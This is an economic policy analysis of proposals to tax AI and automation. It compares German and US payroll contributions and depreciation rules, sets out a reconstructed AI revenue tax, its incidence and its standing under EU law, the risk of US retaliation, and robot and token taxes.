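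It is also unclear whether write-offs mainly lead companies to replace people. Zwick cited studies in which employment stayed the same or rose as companies bought more equipment. In one study, those companies had more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones. This evidence predates today's AI, but it gives some reason to doubt that write-offs are a large part of the problem Gates describes.

### German contributions and write-offs

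In Germany, social contributions in 2026 total 42.3 percent of gross wages, which employers and employees share about equally. *Rechengrößen in der Sozialversicherung 2026* (2025), a table of rates from the employers' association Arbeitgeberverband Lüneburg, lists 18.6 percent for pensions, 17.5 percent for health insurance (including the official average surcharge), 3.6 percent for long-term care and 2.6 percent for unemployment insurance. The research institute IGES (2026) puts the total at 42.5 percent because insurers' actual surcharges in January were slightly above that average. *Bekanntmachung der Beitragssätze in der allgemeinen Rentenversicherung* (2025), a notice in the official gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt, also gives the pension rate.

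A worker who earns €50,000 costs the employer €60,575, including €10,575 in employer contributions. The worker pays about the same amount in contributions out of the €50,000, plus income tax. Cornelißen notes that the state charges none of these contributions on what a machine or software earns.

However, in 2026 nobody pays health or care contributions on earnings above €69,750, or pension and unemployment contributions on earnings above €101,400, so an employer's share can't exceed about €18,100 a year. The employer's share is 12 percent of a €150,000 salary, compared with 21 percent of a €50,000 one. A German company therefore has a stronger tax incentive to replace a call center agent than to replace a senior software engineer, although Gates expects AI to affect both jobs early.

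Germany's tax rules for machines are less generous. A law of July 2025 lets companies deduct up to 30 percent of a machine's remaining value each year, but no more than three times the ordinary yearly rate. It applies to machines bought from July 2025 to the end of 2027. For a machine with an official life of ten years, bought in January, the company can deduct 30 percent of the price in the first year, 21 percent in the second and 14.7 percent in the third. After three years it has deducted about two thirds of the price, compared with 30 percent under equal yearly deductions. Because this accelerated depreciation still spreads the deductions over several years, some tax on the normal return remains.

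Since 2021 the German finance ministry has let companies assume that computers and software last one year and deduct the full price in the year of purchase. A German company can therefore write off automation software as quickly as an American one can, but has to wait longer to deduct the price of a robot arm.

Taxes on labor as a whole are also much higher in Germany. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, calculates in *Taxing Wages* how much of an employer's total labor cost goes to the state. For a single worker on average pay in 2025, the share was 49.3 percent in Germany and 30 percent in the United States. Income tax takes a slightly smaller share of labor costs in Germany (14.2 percent) than in the United States (15.4 percent), so social security contributions account for the whole difference.

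### Benefits, later taxes and the people who build machines

Workers get benefits in return for their contributions, so not all of this is a tax in the ordinary sense. If they valued each euro of contributions as much as a euro of pay, they would accept lower wages in return. The contributions would then be part of their pay, and a robot would be cheaper simply because the employer doesn't have to fund a pension for it.

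That describes at most about half of the German bill. Pension and unemployment contributions make up 21.2 of the 42.3 percentage points, and their benefits depend largely on what each person has earned. The remaining 21.1 points pay for health and care insurance, where people who earn more mostly pay more for broadly the same cover. The state also loses a displaced worker's pension contributions now but saves on the pension only decades later.

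Another reply to Gates is that the state can tax the profits from automation later. This is partly convincing as an argument about revenue. The Tax Foundation expects US corporate tax revenue, relative to the tax rate, to dip for a few years after the 2025 law and return to its earlier trend by the end of the decade. But a later tax on profits doesn't remove the incentive to automate. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), which models companies' decisions to replace workers, shows that a proportional profit tax takes the same share of a company's profit whatever it decides, so the most profitable choice before tax is still the most profitable one afterwards. If automating earns €10 million and keeping the staff earns €9 million, a 30 percent tax leaves €7 million or €6.3 million, so the company still automates.

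A 2025 German law cuts the federal corporate tax rate from 15 to 10 percent in yearly steps between 2028 and 2032. A company that buys a machine now therefore takes most of its deductions at the current rate and pays a lower rate on some of the later income.

I think the best objection is that the people who build machines pay tax on their wages. The price of a robot includes the payroll tax on the engineers who designed it and the workers who assembled it. If domestic wages made up the whole price, the robot would carry as much payroll tax per dollar as the worker it replaced. Labor receives a little over half of the income of US private businesses, so the payroll tax included in the price of an American-made robot might cut its tax advantage roughly in half.

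When a German company buys AI from an American provider, the money goes to chips, electricity, profits and engineers in California, and hardly any of it reaches the German pension system. If the AI replaces a German worker, the employer no longer pays contributions for that worker, and the German state has few new wages to collect contributions from.

### How large the advantage is

The simplest measure of the tax advantage is what an employer saves, beyond the wage, by no longer paying one worker. The table compares this saving with the value of a faster write-off. The figures are based on an interest rate of 5 percent and profit tax rates of 21 percent in the United States and about 30 percent (including local business tax) in Germany.

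| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's contributions on a wage of 50,000 | $3,825 a year | €10,575 a year |
| Employer's and worker's contributions together | $7,650 a year | €21,150 a year |
| Gain from the faster write-off of a 100,000 machine, compared with ten equal deductions | About $4,000, once | About €2,800, once |
| Software that a company buys outright | Full deduction in the first year | Full deduction in the first year |
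| AI that a company buys by the token | Deduction as the company uses it, no payroll tax | Deduction as the company uses it, no social contributions |

For an employer who takes wages as given, social contributions give machines an advantage over workers of about 8 percent of the wage in the United States and 21 percent in Germany. Over time the worker's half of the contributions matters too, because it affects the pay people will accept. Counting both halves, the advantage is about 15 percent in the United States and 42 percent in Germany, without accounting for the benefits workers receive in return.

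This advantage applies in full to AI bought as a service. The immediate write-off helps this kind of AI only indirectly, when a provider writes off its chips and servers and passes some of the saving on to customers. If the US abolished it, a company that replaced its customer support staff with a chatbot billed by usage would still deduct the bills and save the payroll tax.

In Germany, value-added tax reduces the tax advantage of machines for some employers, an exception the debate tends to miss. Faivre and Cen point out that governments outside the US already charge consumption taxes on digital services. Most companies can reclaim value-added tax on what they buy, so it doesn't affect their choice between workers and machines. But banks, insurers and hospitals generally can't reclaim it on purchases for their tax-exempt services. They pay 19 percent on top of the price of an AI service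 and no value-added tax on wages. For a clerk on €50,000, this tax nearly cancels the 21 percent the employer would save in social security contributions by replacing the clerk with AI.

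## How a tax on AI revenue would work

Wildberger's words imply a tax on what AI companies sell to customers in Germany, and anything more detailed is a reconstruction.

The closest existing model is the digital services tax, a national tax on large technology companies' revenue from local users. France, the United Kingdom, Austria, Italy and Spain all have one. An AI revenue tax could copy most of its design from these taxes. The table reconstructs Wildberger's proposal by using their design wherever he gave no details, and none of the numbers in it are his.

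| Element | Reconstruction | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Tax base | Revenue, without value-added tax, from selling AI products and services to customers in Germany | Wildberger's "revenue from this technology", read narrowly |
| Rate | 3 percent | France |
| Threshold | Corporate groups with at least €750 million of revenue worldwide and €25 million of AI revenue in Germany | France and Austria |
| Allowance | No tax on the first €25 million of German AI revenue | United Kingdom |
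| Who files and pays | The company that sells the AI | All digital services taxes |

Under these rules, a large company with €200 million of AI sales in Germany would pay 3 percent of €175 million, or €5.25 million a year.

### Which sales count as AI revenue

Chatbot subscriptions and the fees software developers pay for tokens are clearly AI revenue. Translation services and coding assistants should count too, because the model does nearly all the work the customer pays for. Otherwise, an AI company could avoid the tax by repackaging its model as a new product.

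The tax is harder to apply when AI is bundled with other software. Suppose a company sells an office suite for €20 a month and an AI assistant for another €10. As long as the two have separate prices, the tax office can read the AI revenue off the invoice. Then the company drops the separate prices and sells everything for €30. A 3% tax on the whole subscription would come to 90 cents a month, but it would also fall on older programs such as the spreadsheet. Exempting the subscription would encourage software companies to bundle. Taxing a third of it, or 30 cents, seems fair while people remember the old prices, but within a few years nobody will know what the suite would cost without AI. The law could instead set a fixed share, such as a third of the revenue of any software with a built-in language model, which would be crude but would reduce disputes.

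The EU's AI Act has a category that would suit a tax on AI revenue: general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The tax would then apply to whatever a company earns by letting customers use such a model. The Act's definition of an AI system is far too broad for a tax, because it roughly covers any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. That would include the systems that choose which advertisement to show, so most of Google's advertising revenue would count as AI revenue.

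On the widest reading of Wildberger's words, the tax would also cover revenue that companies make with the help of AI, such as the fees of a law firm that drafts contracts with a chatbot. Such a tax would soon apply to nearly every company's sales. The European Commission proposed something similar in 2025, an annual contribution from all companies above a certain size. According to *In welche Richtung die Digitalsteuer gehen kann* (Rudl, 2026), the German government was among those who resisted it, and the latest draft of the EU budget no longer contains it. Given that resistance, the German government would be unlikely to introduce a similar tax itself.

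Even a well-defined tax on AI revenue would miss AI that nobody sells. A bank that downloads a free model and runs it on its own servers buys no AI service, so there is no revenue to tax, even if the model replaces a whole department. Few companies would build their own systems just to avoid a 3 percent tax, but more would at 20 percent.

### Thresholds, locations and tax returns

The tax office would have to apply the thresholds to whole corporate groups, because otherwise a company could split itself into subsidiaries that each stay below them. The allowance prevents a sudden jump in tax at the threshold. Without it, a company with €24.9 million of German AI revenue would pay nothing, while one with €25.1 million would pay €753,000 instead of €3,000.

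A worldwide revenue threshold of €750 million would probably spare Black Forest Labs, one of the European developers Wildberger praised, but it would not limit the tax to American companies. SAP, the German business software maker, has revenue of more than €30 billion a year and sells AI functions as part of its products, so it would pay the tax and face the bundling problem in its most severe form.

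Assigning a sale to Germany is fairly easy because companies already do it for value-added tax. When a consumer subscribes to a digital service, the seller works out where that person lives using evidence such as the billing address, the country of the payment card and the location of the internet connection. Business customers supply an address and a tax number.

Billing addresses don't reliably show where multinational customers use AI. Suppose a carmaker buys 50,000 AI licenses through its Irish subsidiary, and 20,000 of the employees who use them work in Germany. Germany could tax 40 percent of the sale if revenue were assigned by user location, but none of it if revenue were assigned by billing address. Digital services taxes are generally based on user location. France, for example, multiplies a company's worldwide revenue from a taxable service by the share of users who are in France.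 For AI, the share of paid use would be a better measure than the number of users, because people on free plans bring in no subscription revenue.

The AI company would calculate the tax itself, file a return and pay, even if it had no office in Germany. The alternative is to make German customers withhold 3 percent of each bill. That might work for large companies, but it would be impractical for individuals with chatbot subscriptions.

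### What digital services taxes cover and raise

Existing digital services taxes don't try to define a technology. They list a few kinds of business, which is much easier to administer.

| | France | United Kingdom | Austria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 3% | 2% | 5% |
| Taxed revenue | Online platforms and advertising based on user data | Search engines, social media and online marketplaces | Online advertising |
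| Worldwide threshold | €750 million | £500 million | €750 million |
| National threshold | €25 million | £25 million | €25 million |
| Receipts | €680 million (2023) | About £800 million (2024–25) | €124 million (2024) |

The French figures come from Thomadakis's *A common EU digital tax*, a study for the European Parliament, and the Austrian receipts from heise online's *Weimer wants to continue taxing digital platforms*. Receipts have grown quickly without any increase in rates. France's tax brought in €375 million in 2020 and about 80 percent more in 2023. Receipts from a tax on AI revenue would presumably grow in the same way, which is much of its attraction for a finance minister.

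Austria's high rate goes back to an older advertising tax. Since 2000 the country had charged 5 percent on advertising in newspapers, on posters and on television, but not online. This favored Google over local newspapers, and the digital tax of 2020 was partly meant to correct that. Germany has no such tax on traditional software or consulting, so an AI revenue tax there would introduce unequal treatment between AI and its traditional competitors instead of removing it, as Austria's tax did for advertising.

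The EU may soon have a digital services tax of its own. In late November 2026, European Council President António Costa included one in his compromise for the next EU budget. It would charge 3 percent on revenue from online advertising, online marketplaces and other intermediaries, and the sale of user data. Companies would pay if they had at least €750 million of revenue worldwide and €50 million in the EU. According to Rudl, the tax is expected to raise €5 billion a year, all of it for the EU budget.

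This is almost the same tax that the European Commission proposed in 2018. According to testimony by the Tax Foundation (2026), the Commission then expected it to raise between €1.3 billion and €5 billion a year, but the plan failed because the member states did not agree unanimously. They would have to do so this time too. *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech* (Kitson, 2026) lists France, Italy, Spain and Denmark among the supporters and Ireland, Sweden, Malta and the Netherlands among the reluctant. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen spoke of "broad support", according to *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts* (The Brussels Times, 2026), but the 2018 plan also had broad support. The current draft only asks the EU institutions to work out a directive, if possible in 2027.

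Under the EU proposal or the French tax, an AI company would owe tax on advertisements it shows next to a chatbot's answers, and perhaps on commissions when the chatbot books a hotel. It would owe nothing on subscriptions, such as the €20 a month that a user pays for the chatbot, or on tokens. Wildberger's tax would therefore fill a gap in the EU levy more than duplicate it.

### Who would bear the tax

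The AI company sends in the money, but it may recover some of it from its customers. In a competitive market, economists can calculate how much from two elasticities. The supply elasticity is the percentage by which sellers increase the amount they offer when the price they receive rises by 1 percent. The demand elasticity is the percentage by which customers buy less when the price they pay rises by 1 percent. For a small tax:

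Share passed on to customers = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

The side of the market that responds more to price changes bears less of the tax. If the supply elasticity is 3 and the demand elasticity is 1, customers bear 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 75 percent, of it. A 3 percent tax on an AI service that cost €100 would then raise the price to about €102.25, and the seller would keep about €99.25.

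When only one country imposes the tax, sellers can usually shift their supply elsewhere more easily. A provider can use the same chips to serve customers in Germany, Canada or Japan, so if the amount it keeps after tax falls in Germany, it can serve other countries instead. Supply to Germany is therefore much more elastic than supply to the world. With a supply elasticity of 20, German customers would bear 95 percent of the tax.

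However, the formula assumes many competitors, and a handful of companies dominate the market for the best models. A dominant seller has already chosen the price that earns it the most. If serving another customer cost nothing, the tax would give the company no reason to raise that price, because it would keep 97 percent of its revenue whatever it charged. Traditional software comes close to this case, but each AI answer uses computing time, and a tax on revenue allows no deduction for that cost. A dominant AI company would therefore pass on part of the tax, and it would pass on more if its computing costs were higher relative to its price.

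Companies have mostly passed digital services taxes on to their customers as a surcharge. Amazon raised its fees for French sellers by about 3 percent in 2019 and for British sellers by 2 percent in 2020, in line with the tax rates. In November 2020, Google began adding 2 percent to bills for advertisements shown in Britain and 5 percent for those shown in Austria.

This is good evidence that the companies tried to pass on the whole tax, but weaker evidence that they succeeded. Google sells much of its advertising by auction. An advertiser willing to pay €1 for a click, including the surcharge, can respond to a 5 percent surcharge by bidding about 95 cents. If every advertiser does this, their total bill stays the same and Google bears the tax. Amazon's sellers have less room to respond, though some may have absorbed the higher fees without raising prices for shoppers. The effect would be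 even harder to observe with AI, because a provider could pass on the tax by delaying a price cut that customers didn't know was coming.

Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry's main association, said in response to an earlier plan for a digital levy that any surcharge would lead "directly or indirectly" to higher prices. It gave no figures, and it is not neutral, because its members might pay the levy. Still, its claim is probably more right than wrong for business AI.

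The US State Department objects that an EU tax unfairly targets American companies and harms consumers. Both objections can be partly true, but the more of the tax European customers bear, the less American companies lose.

If German employers bore the whole tax, their AI would cost 3 percent more. That is small next to the 21 percent of wages they can save in social contributions.

### Losses and stacked taxes

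A revenue tax also falls on companies that lose money. If an AI start-up that is part of a large group had €100 million of German sales and a loss of €20 million, a 3 percent tax with no allowance would add €3 million to that loss.

Among profitable companies, the tax takes a larger share of profit from those with lower margins. A company that keeps €40 of every €100 in sales pays 7.5 percent of its profit, one that keeps €10 pays 30 percent, and one that keeps €3 pays all of it. The tax could therefore be light for a dominant provider but very heavy for a rival that is cutting prices to catch up, which is nearly the opposite of what people who want to "tax big tech" intend.

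Under Britain's 2 percent digital services tax, a company with a low margin on its British business can choose to pay 0.8 times that margin on its taxable revenue instead. A company with a 1 percent margin pays 0.8 percent, and one with a loss pays nothing. Germany could copy the rule, but the tax office would then have to check the company's costs as well as its sales, and companies are good at finding costs that lower their reported margin.

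The second defect is that the tax accumulates when one taxed company sells to another. Suppose a model developer sells €60 of tokens to a software company. The software company builds an assistant and sells it for €100 to an IT service provider, which installs it for a German insurer for €150. If all three pay 3 percent of their sales, the state collects €1.80, €3 and €4.50, a total of €9.30, or 6.2 percent of the final price. A single company that did all three jobs would pay only €4.50. The tax therefore gives companies an incentive to merge and customers an incentive to buy from large companies that do all three jobs themselves.

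The €750 million threshold can reverse this result. If only the model developer is large enough to pay, the state collects €1.80 from the chain of three and still €4.50 from the single large company. This is better for small companies, although the developer will pass some of its tax on to the software maker through higher prices. Experts in Kipper's article warned that an AI tax would threaten Germany's *Mittelstand*, its small and medium-sized companies. With a high threshold, the threat would come mainly from these higher prices rather than from tax bills.

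The cleanest way to prevent stacking is to let each company deduct the tax its suppliers have paid, as under value-added tax. Another is to exempt sales to companies that resell the AI. Both require someone to trace which purchase went into which product.

### Why anyone would tax revenue

Given these defects, the case for a revenue tax depends on profits being hard to tax. Suppose an American AI company sells €100 million of services to German customers through an Irish subsidiary, which has €40 million left after the cost of providing them. The subsidiary can pay most of that to a sister company elsewhere for the right to use the model. The group's only taxable presence in Germany is a sales office in Munich that costs €5 million a year to run. The group pays the office those costs plus 5 percent, so the office makes a profit of €250,000 and pays about €75,000 in tax. A 3 percent tax on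 the German revenue would bring in €3 million before any allowance.

Two companies with the same owner can shift profit between countries by adjusting what one charges the other for the right to use a model, as long as they can defend the price to an auditor, but they can't change where a customer in Hamburg is located. The British government gave much the same reason for its tax, complaining of a "misalignment" between where digital companies pay tax on their profits and where they create value (quoted in Binkley, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tax on European imports*). Wildberger's demand that companies pay tax in Germany on growth that arises there fits the same argument.

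Governments have looked for ways to fix profit taxes instead. The OECD has spent years negotiating a deal that would let countries tax a share of the largest companies' profits based on where their customers are. The talks have produced no agreement that would replace digital services taxes, according to the Tax Foundation. German finance minister Lars Klingbeil has put more effort into minimum taxation, which makes large companies pay at least 15 percent on their profits. A minimum tax makes shifting profits less attractive, but it doesn't ensure that the revenue goes to the country where the customers live.

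Taxing revenue also has less of an advantage for AI than for advertising. A company can't easily move AI sales out of Germany, but it can keep them out of the tax base by counting them as sales of something else, such as an office suite that includes AI.

### Value-added tax and EU law

Germany already taxes AI sales through value-added tax (VAT). A consumer who pays €20 a month for a chatbot pays €3.19 of it in VAT, at the standard rate of 19 percent. The provider keeps €16.81, and a 3 percent AI tax on that would come to about 50 cents. Most business customers reclaim the VAT, but they could not reclaim an AI revenue tax.

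EU member states cannot simply charge a higher rate of VAT on AI, because EU law allows them one standard rate and some reduced rates, but no increased rate.

A member state also may not introduce a second VAT under another name. Article 401 of the EU's VAT Directive allows other national taxes only if they don't amount to turnover taxes. Under the case law of the Court of Justice of the EU, a national tax breaks this rule only if it has all four essential features of VAT: it applies generally to transactions in goods and services, it is proportional to the price, the state charges it at every stage of production and distribution, and each business deducts the tax already paid at earlier stages, so that the consumer finally bears it.

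The court applied this test in March 2020, when it ruled on a challenge by Vodafone's Hungarian subsidiary to Hungary's tax on telephone companies' turnover. The rates rose from zero to 6.5 percent as a company's turnover grew. The court found that the tax was not a second VAT, since the state did not charge it at each stage and companies could not deduct earlier payments. An AI revenue tax would pass for the same reasons. The lack of a deduction makes it a poor tax, because the tax stacks, but also helps to make it legal. Germany could probably add a deduction and keep the tax legal, because a tax on AI alone doesn't apply to transactions generally.

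Vodafone also argued that the tax discriminated against foreigners, and Tesco, the British supermarket chain, made the same argument about a similar Hungarian tax on retailers. In both markets the largest companies were mostly foreign-owned, so the high rates fell mostly on them. The court still accepted both taxes. It reasoned that turnover was a neutral criterion and an indicator of a company's ability to pay, and that the largest companies just happened to be foreign-owned. The rulings are encouraging for Germany, since a high threshold would apply mostly to American groups, many of which sell through Irish subsidiaries that EU law protects.

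A third judgment on the same day went partly against Hungary, which taxed advertising revenue and had fined Google's Irish company for failing to register. The fines could reach about €3 million within days. The court allowed Hungary to require registration but found the fines disproportionate compared with those for domestic companies. Germany could therefore require a foreign AI company to file a tax return, but the penalties for not filing would have to be similar to those for a German company.

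Germany's constitution may be the harder obstacle. In 2017 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a tax on nuclear fuel because it fit none of the types of tax that the constitution lists, and ruled that the federal parliament can't invent new types. An AI revenue tax would have to qualify as one of the listed types, perhaps as a turnover tax or a tax on transactions. Its type would also determine who gets the money. The federal government and the states share turnover taxes, but most taxes on transactions go to the states alone, so the tax might raise nothing for the federal budget.

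### The German platform levy

Germany has discussed such a tax before without introducing it. In their 2025 agreement, the coalition parties promised to examine a levy on online platforms that use media content, with the proceeds going to the media. In May 2025 Wolfram Weimer, the minister of state for culture, proposed a rate of 10 percent for companies such as Google and Meta.

His colleagues showed little enthusiasm. Economics minister Katherina Reiche, who would later oppose Wildberger's tax too, wanted fewer trade barriers while the EU was negotiating over American tariffs, as heise online's *Digital tax push hit* reports. Weimer's spokesperson soon mentioned a voluntary commitment by the companies as an alternative. Chancellor Friedrich Merz said that introducing a digital tax without causing a new dispute with the US would be like "squaring the circle". Wildberger favored a "fair system"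 of digital taxation but said it was not his top priority, according to osna.fm's *Prioritizing Local Tech Growth*. His position on AI a year later sounded similar.

The government couldn't decide whether it wanted a tax or a levy, and the choice matters for retraining. Money from a German tax goes into the general budget, so a link between AI revenue and retraining would be a political promise that the next government could drop. A special levy can have its own fund, but the Constitutional Court allows one only if the payers form a distinct group with a particular responsibility for the purpose, and normally only if the money benefits them. Platforms that profit from journalism might just meet these conditions. AI companies would have a good chance of defeating a levy for retraining in court by arguing that employers, not they, dismissed the clerks, and that training those clerks as nurses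 does nothing for AI companies.

In December 2026, a year and a half after Weimer's proposal, his office told Rudl that it was still examining the matter with an open mind. Meanwhile, others have also sought money from the technology companies. In September the SPD's parliamentary group planned higher taxes on productivity gains from AI and on large technology companies, and the internet industry association eco (2026) rejected the plan at once. Costa wants his digital tax to fund the EU budget, Weimer wants a levy for the media, and Wildberger wants money to retrain workers. Each new charge makes the next one harder to pass, even though the companies could in principle pay them all.

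### American retaliation

On 26 June 2026, President Donald Trump threatened to put a 100 percent tariff on all goods from any country that taxes the digital services of American companies. He wrote that the tariff would come "immediately" and override existing trade deals. The EU had just completed a deal that caps American tariffs on most of its goods at 15 percent but does not cover digital taxes.

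Trump probably can't act that fast. In February, the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs he had imposed under an emergency law. Swanson and Smialek (2026), in *Trump Threatens to Impose 100% Tariff on European Countries Over Tech Taxes*, explain that his other legal powers typically take longer. He would most likely use Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US impose tariffs in response to unfair trade practices after an investigation. The US has already investigated the digital taxes of France, Austria, Italy and Spain under Section 301, so tariffs on those countries could come sooner. Germany has no such tax, so tariffs on it would presumably require a new investigation.

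These threats have had mixed results. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, after Trump broke off trade talks over it. France has kept its tax since 2019. Earlier in June 2026, Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on French wine, but he had not imposed it when he made the broader threat. The US does use Section 301 against Europe, however. In November, the Office of the US Trade Representative proposed a 15 percent tariff on EU goods. Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods and up to 20% on China* (2026) reports that the proposal is open for comment until 5 January 2027. USTR (2026) gives the reason as excess manufacturing capacity, not digital taxes.

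Europeans have become bolder since Trump's party did badly in the midterm elections. Siegfried Mureșan, a Romanian member of the European Parliament's budget team, thinks trade threats have become less likely. Germany, which long opposed an EU digital tax, now seems open to it. But the State Department repeated its opposition in late November, and Trump doesn't need Congress to start a Section 301 case.

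Germany is unusually exposed to US tariffs because it exported around €160 billion of goods to the US in 2024. Even a small chance of a 100 percent tariff on those goods could outweigh the €30 million that a 3 percent tax would raise from each billion euros of AI sales. Acting through the EU would spread the risk across 27 countries, but the revenue would go to the EU budget unless the members agreed otherwise.

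Germany could try to make the tax look less anti-American by lowering the threshold so that many German companies paid it too. That would bring in the *Mittelstand* and increase stacking. A high threshold keeps the tax simple and spares small companies, and the Hungarian judgments suggest that EU law would allow it, but the US government has never accepted that a neutral threshold makes a tax neutral.

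## How a tax on robots, tokens or replaced labor would work

An AI revenue tax is charged on what the seller earns, while a robot tax of the kind Gates wants has to influence an employer's choice between a machine and a worker by raising the machine's relative cost. Gates has suggested taxing robots and AI tokens. In an interview reported by The News International, he also suggested taxing a "unit of labour", on which employers would owe the same payroll tax as for a human worker. He has given no rate for robots or tokens, and no legal definition of any of the three. The designs in this section are therefore other people's proposals or reconstructions.

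### A charge per robot

The simplest robot tax would work like a car tax. A factory would register its robots and pay a fixed amount for each one every year. The tax office could check the factory's return against the suppliers' records, because the major robot makers already report their installations to the International Federation of Robotics.

The federation counts only industrial robots, as an international standard defines them. *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation* (Braun, 2026) quotes the standard, which requires an automatic, reprogrammable machine that can do several kinds of job and moves in three or more axes, such as a welding arm in a car factory. This excludes chatbots. It also excludes equipment without multiple axes, even if people call it a robot, such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner, which the economist Daisuke Adachi gives as an example. A manufacturer could avoid the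 tax by replacing one arm with several simpler machines that each move in only two axes.

A wider definition would cause a different problem, because it is much harder to say how many robots a customer service program amounts to than to count the welding arms in a factory. In 2017 the industry association EUnited Robotics asked lawmakers to stop using the word "robot" for a wide range of artificial intelligence, according to *European Parliament’s motion on robotics regulation may bolster bureaucracy* (Heney, 2017). The association had an interest in a narrow definition, but its objection was reasonable.

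The number of robots is also a poor measure of the work they do. Robots cost between $20,000 and $400,000, according to Braun, so an annual charge of $2,000 per robot would be 10 percent of the price of the cheapest and 0.5 percent of the price of the most expensive. A tax on the purchase price would fix this, but it would still fall mostly on makers of cars and electronics, where robots are most common, and miss office work.

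The European Parliament considered a robot levy in 2017. A report on legal rules for robots by Mady Delvaux, a Social Democrat from Luxembourg, included the idea that robot owners should help pay to support or retrain the workers their robots replaced. On 16 February the Parliament called for EU rules on ethics and liability but rejected the levy, Insurance Journal (2017) reported. Delvaux blamed a "coalition of the right", according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income*. The robotics federation welcomed the result and told Reuters that the tax would have harmed innovation and competitiveness, New Atlas reported.

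The published counts for this vote cover the whole resolution, so they don't show how many members opposed the levy. New Atlas and Agence Europe report 396 to 123, while the summary in the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics* (2017) gives 451 to 138. A vote for the levy wouldn't have created a tax either, because the resolution was a recommendation to the European Commission, which could decline it if it gave reasons.

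### South Korea's smaller tax credit

A government that already gives companies tax breaks for machines can reduce those breaks. South Korea announced such a reform in 2017, and it took effect in 2018. Since 2002, companies there had been able to subtract part of the price of automation equipment from their tax bill, on top of the usual depreciation. The reform cut this tax credit from 5 to 3 percent of the price for medium-sized companies and from 3 to 1 percent for large ones. Small companies kept their 7 percent credit unless they belonged to a large business group.

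South Korea reduced its subsidies for robots but never taxed them. Yoon (2017), in *Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot tax'*, described the plan as a first move that might help slow automation, and people kept calling it a robot tax. Braun attributes the cut to a new government that wanted to reduce inequality and help small companies compete with large ones. The same government also cut a credit for safety equipment.

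The reform cost a medium-sized company $2,000 on a $100,000 robot. A slower write-off can cost about as much. Braun's figures imply that, with a 24 percent profit tax and a 5 percent interest rate, a company would lose about $1,800 in present value if it had to deduct the price in ten equal parts instead of taking an extra 40 percent in the first year.

However, a credit is easier to administer than a slower write-off. A company that wants the credit has to show that its machine is on the list of eligible equipment. If automation equipment had a slower write-off than other machines, the company would want to show that its machine was not automation, and the tax office would have to prove, for example, that a packaging line with a robot arm at one end was automation.

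Braun and four co-authors compared robot installations in South Korean and Japanese industries from 2014 to 2021. After the reform, South Korean industries installed about 30 percent fewer robots a year relative to their Japanese counterparts. Within South Korea, installations fell most in industries where the reform affected a large share of companies. Consistent with this, *Robots on Sale* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2024) found that companies eligible for a Japanese equipment credit adopted more robots.

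The direction of the effect is believable, but its size is hard to accept. Companies rarely buy 30 percent less of something because its price has risen by 2 percent. When Braun and her co-authors measured the change in the number of robots rather than in percent, the difference from Japan was not statistically significant. They also note that the reform was part of a broader political shift, which probably changed what companies expected from future policy. South Korean companies may have cut their orders partly because they expected less favorable policies to follow.

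The study found no clear change in employment on average. Older and larger companies, which can usually raise money more easily, increased their number of employees by about 4 percent. Their wage bills barely grew, which suggests they mostly hired low-paid workers. Younger and smaller companies cut investment and didn't hire more people. An earlier version by Holtmann, Braun and colleagues simply reported that affected companies had increased employment. Braun also summarizes a 2024 study by Kang, Lee and Quach, which found 3.8 percent more employment but lower earnings per worker in one group of mid-sized companies.

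So making robots slightly more expensive may have led some companies to hire people, though not in especially good jobs. This evidence is about machines in factories, and the debate has since moved beyond them. *Don't tax the robot*, a September 2025 commentary in The Korea Times, also argued against a "token tax".

### What a token measures

Before a language model reads a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The provider counts the tokens the customer sends and those the model produces, and charges a price per million for each. For example, a customer who sends 2,000 tokens at €2 per million and receives 500 at €10 per million would pay €0.009. Because the provider already records these counts for billing, it would be the natural one to report and pay a token tax.

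The tax could be a fixed amount per token. In May 2026 the American investor Mark Cuban proposed that commercial AI providers pay less than 50 cents per million tokens, according to Digital Today. A tax of 50 cents would equal 5 percent of the price of a model that costs $10 per million tokens, and 100 percent of the price of one that costs 50 cents. If the cheaper model's price fell to 5 cents, the tax would be ten times the price.

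*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) summarizes a similar objection to Cuban's plan from Dave Friedman. He argued that token prices had been falling roughly 200-fold a year, so a fixed rate would either become confiscatory or need constant cuts until almost nothing was left. That pace can only apply to models of a given ability, because customers keep moving to newer, more expensive ones. But even a much slower fall would soon make a fixed rate unworkable.

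Friedman also pointed out that providers write their own tokenizers and could reduce the count without changing the service. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) note in *Position* that the same sentence can already contain different numbers of tokens for different models, and that translating it changes the number again. Many models also produce hidden "reasoning" tokens before they answer. One model might use 1,000 tokens to check an invoice and another 10,000, although both would replace the same ten minutes of a clerk's work.

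Irwin and colleagues still prefer taxing tokens to taxing the computing operations that a model performs. If a provider makes its model twice as efficient, the model can write the same 1,000 tokens of website code with half the operations, so a tax on operations would fall by half for the same work. This is a good argument against taxing operations, but it also applies to tokens, because a provider can train its model to write the same website in 500 tokens.

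A tax on the customer's bill avoids most of these problems. If a customer pays €1,000 for tokens, a 10 percent tax is €100, regardless of how the provider counted them. Irwin and colleagues propose a percentage tax of this kind. In effect, this is an AI revenue tax on everything that providers sell by the token. For a company that sells nothing else, a 3 percent token tax would be the same as the 3 percent AI revenue tax reconstructed from Wildberger's remarks. Wildberger's and Gates's proposals may therefore differ less in law than they seem to.

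### Token taxes proposed in 2026

American politicians and business leaders have proposed both versions.

| Proposal | Tax base | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Cuban | Number of tokens that commercial providers process | Less than 50 cents per million |
| Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo | Customers' token charges | 10% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Revenue from the use of AI models | 3% |
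| Bill in the US House of Representatives | Value of tokens or revenue from AI services, whichever yields more tax | 2% of token value or 3% of revenue, rising with unemployment |
| Irwin and colleagues | Consumers' token charges | A percentage, with 10% as an example |

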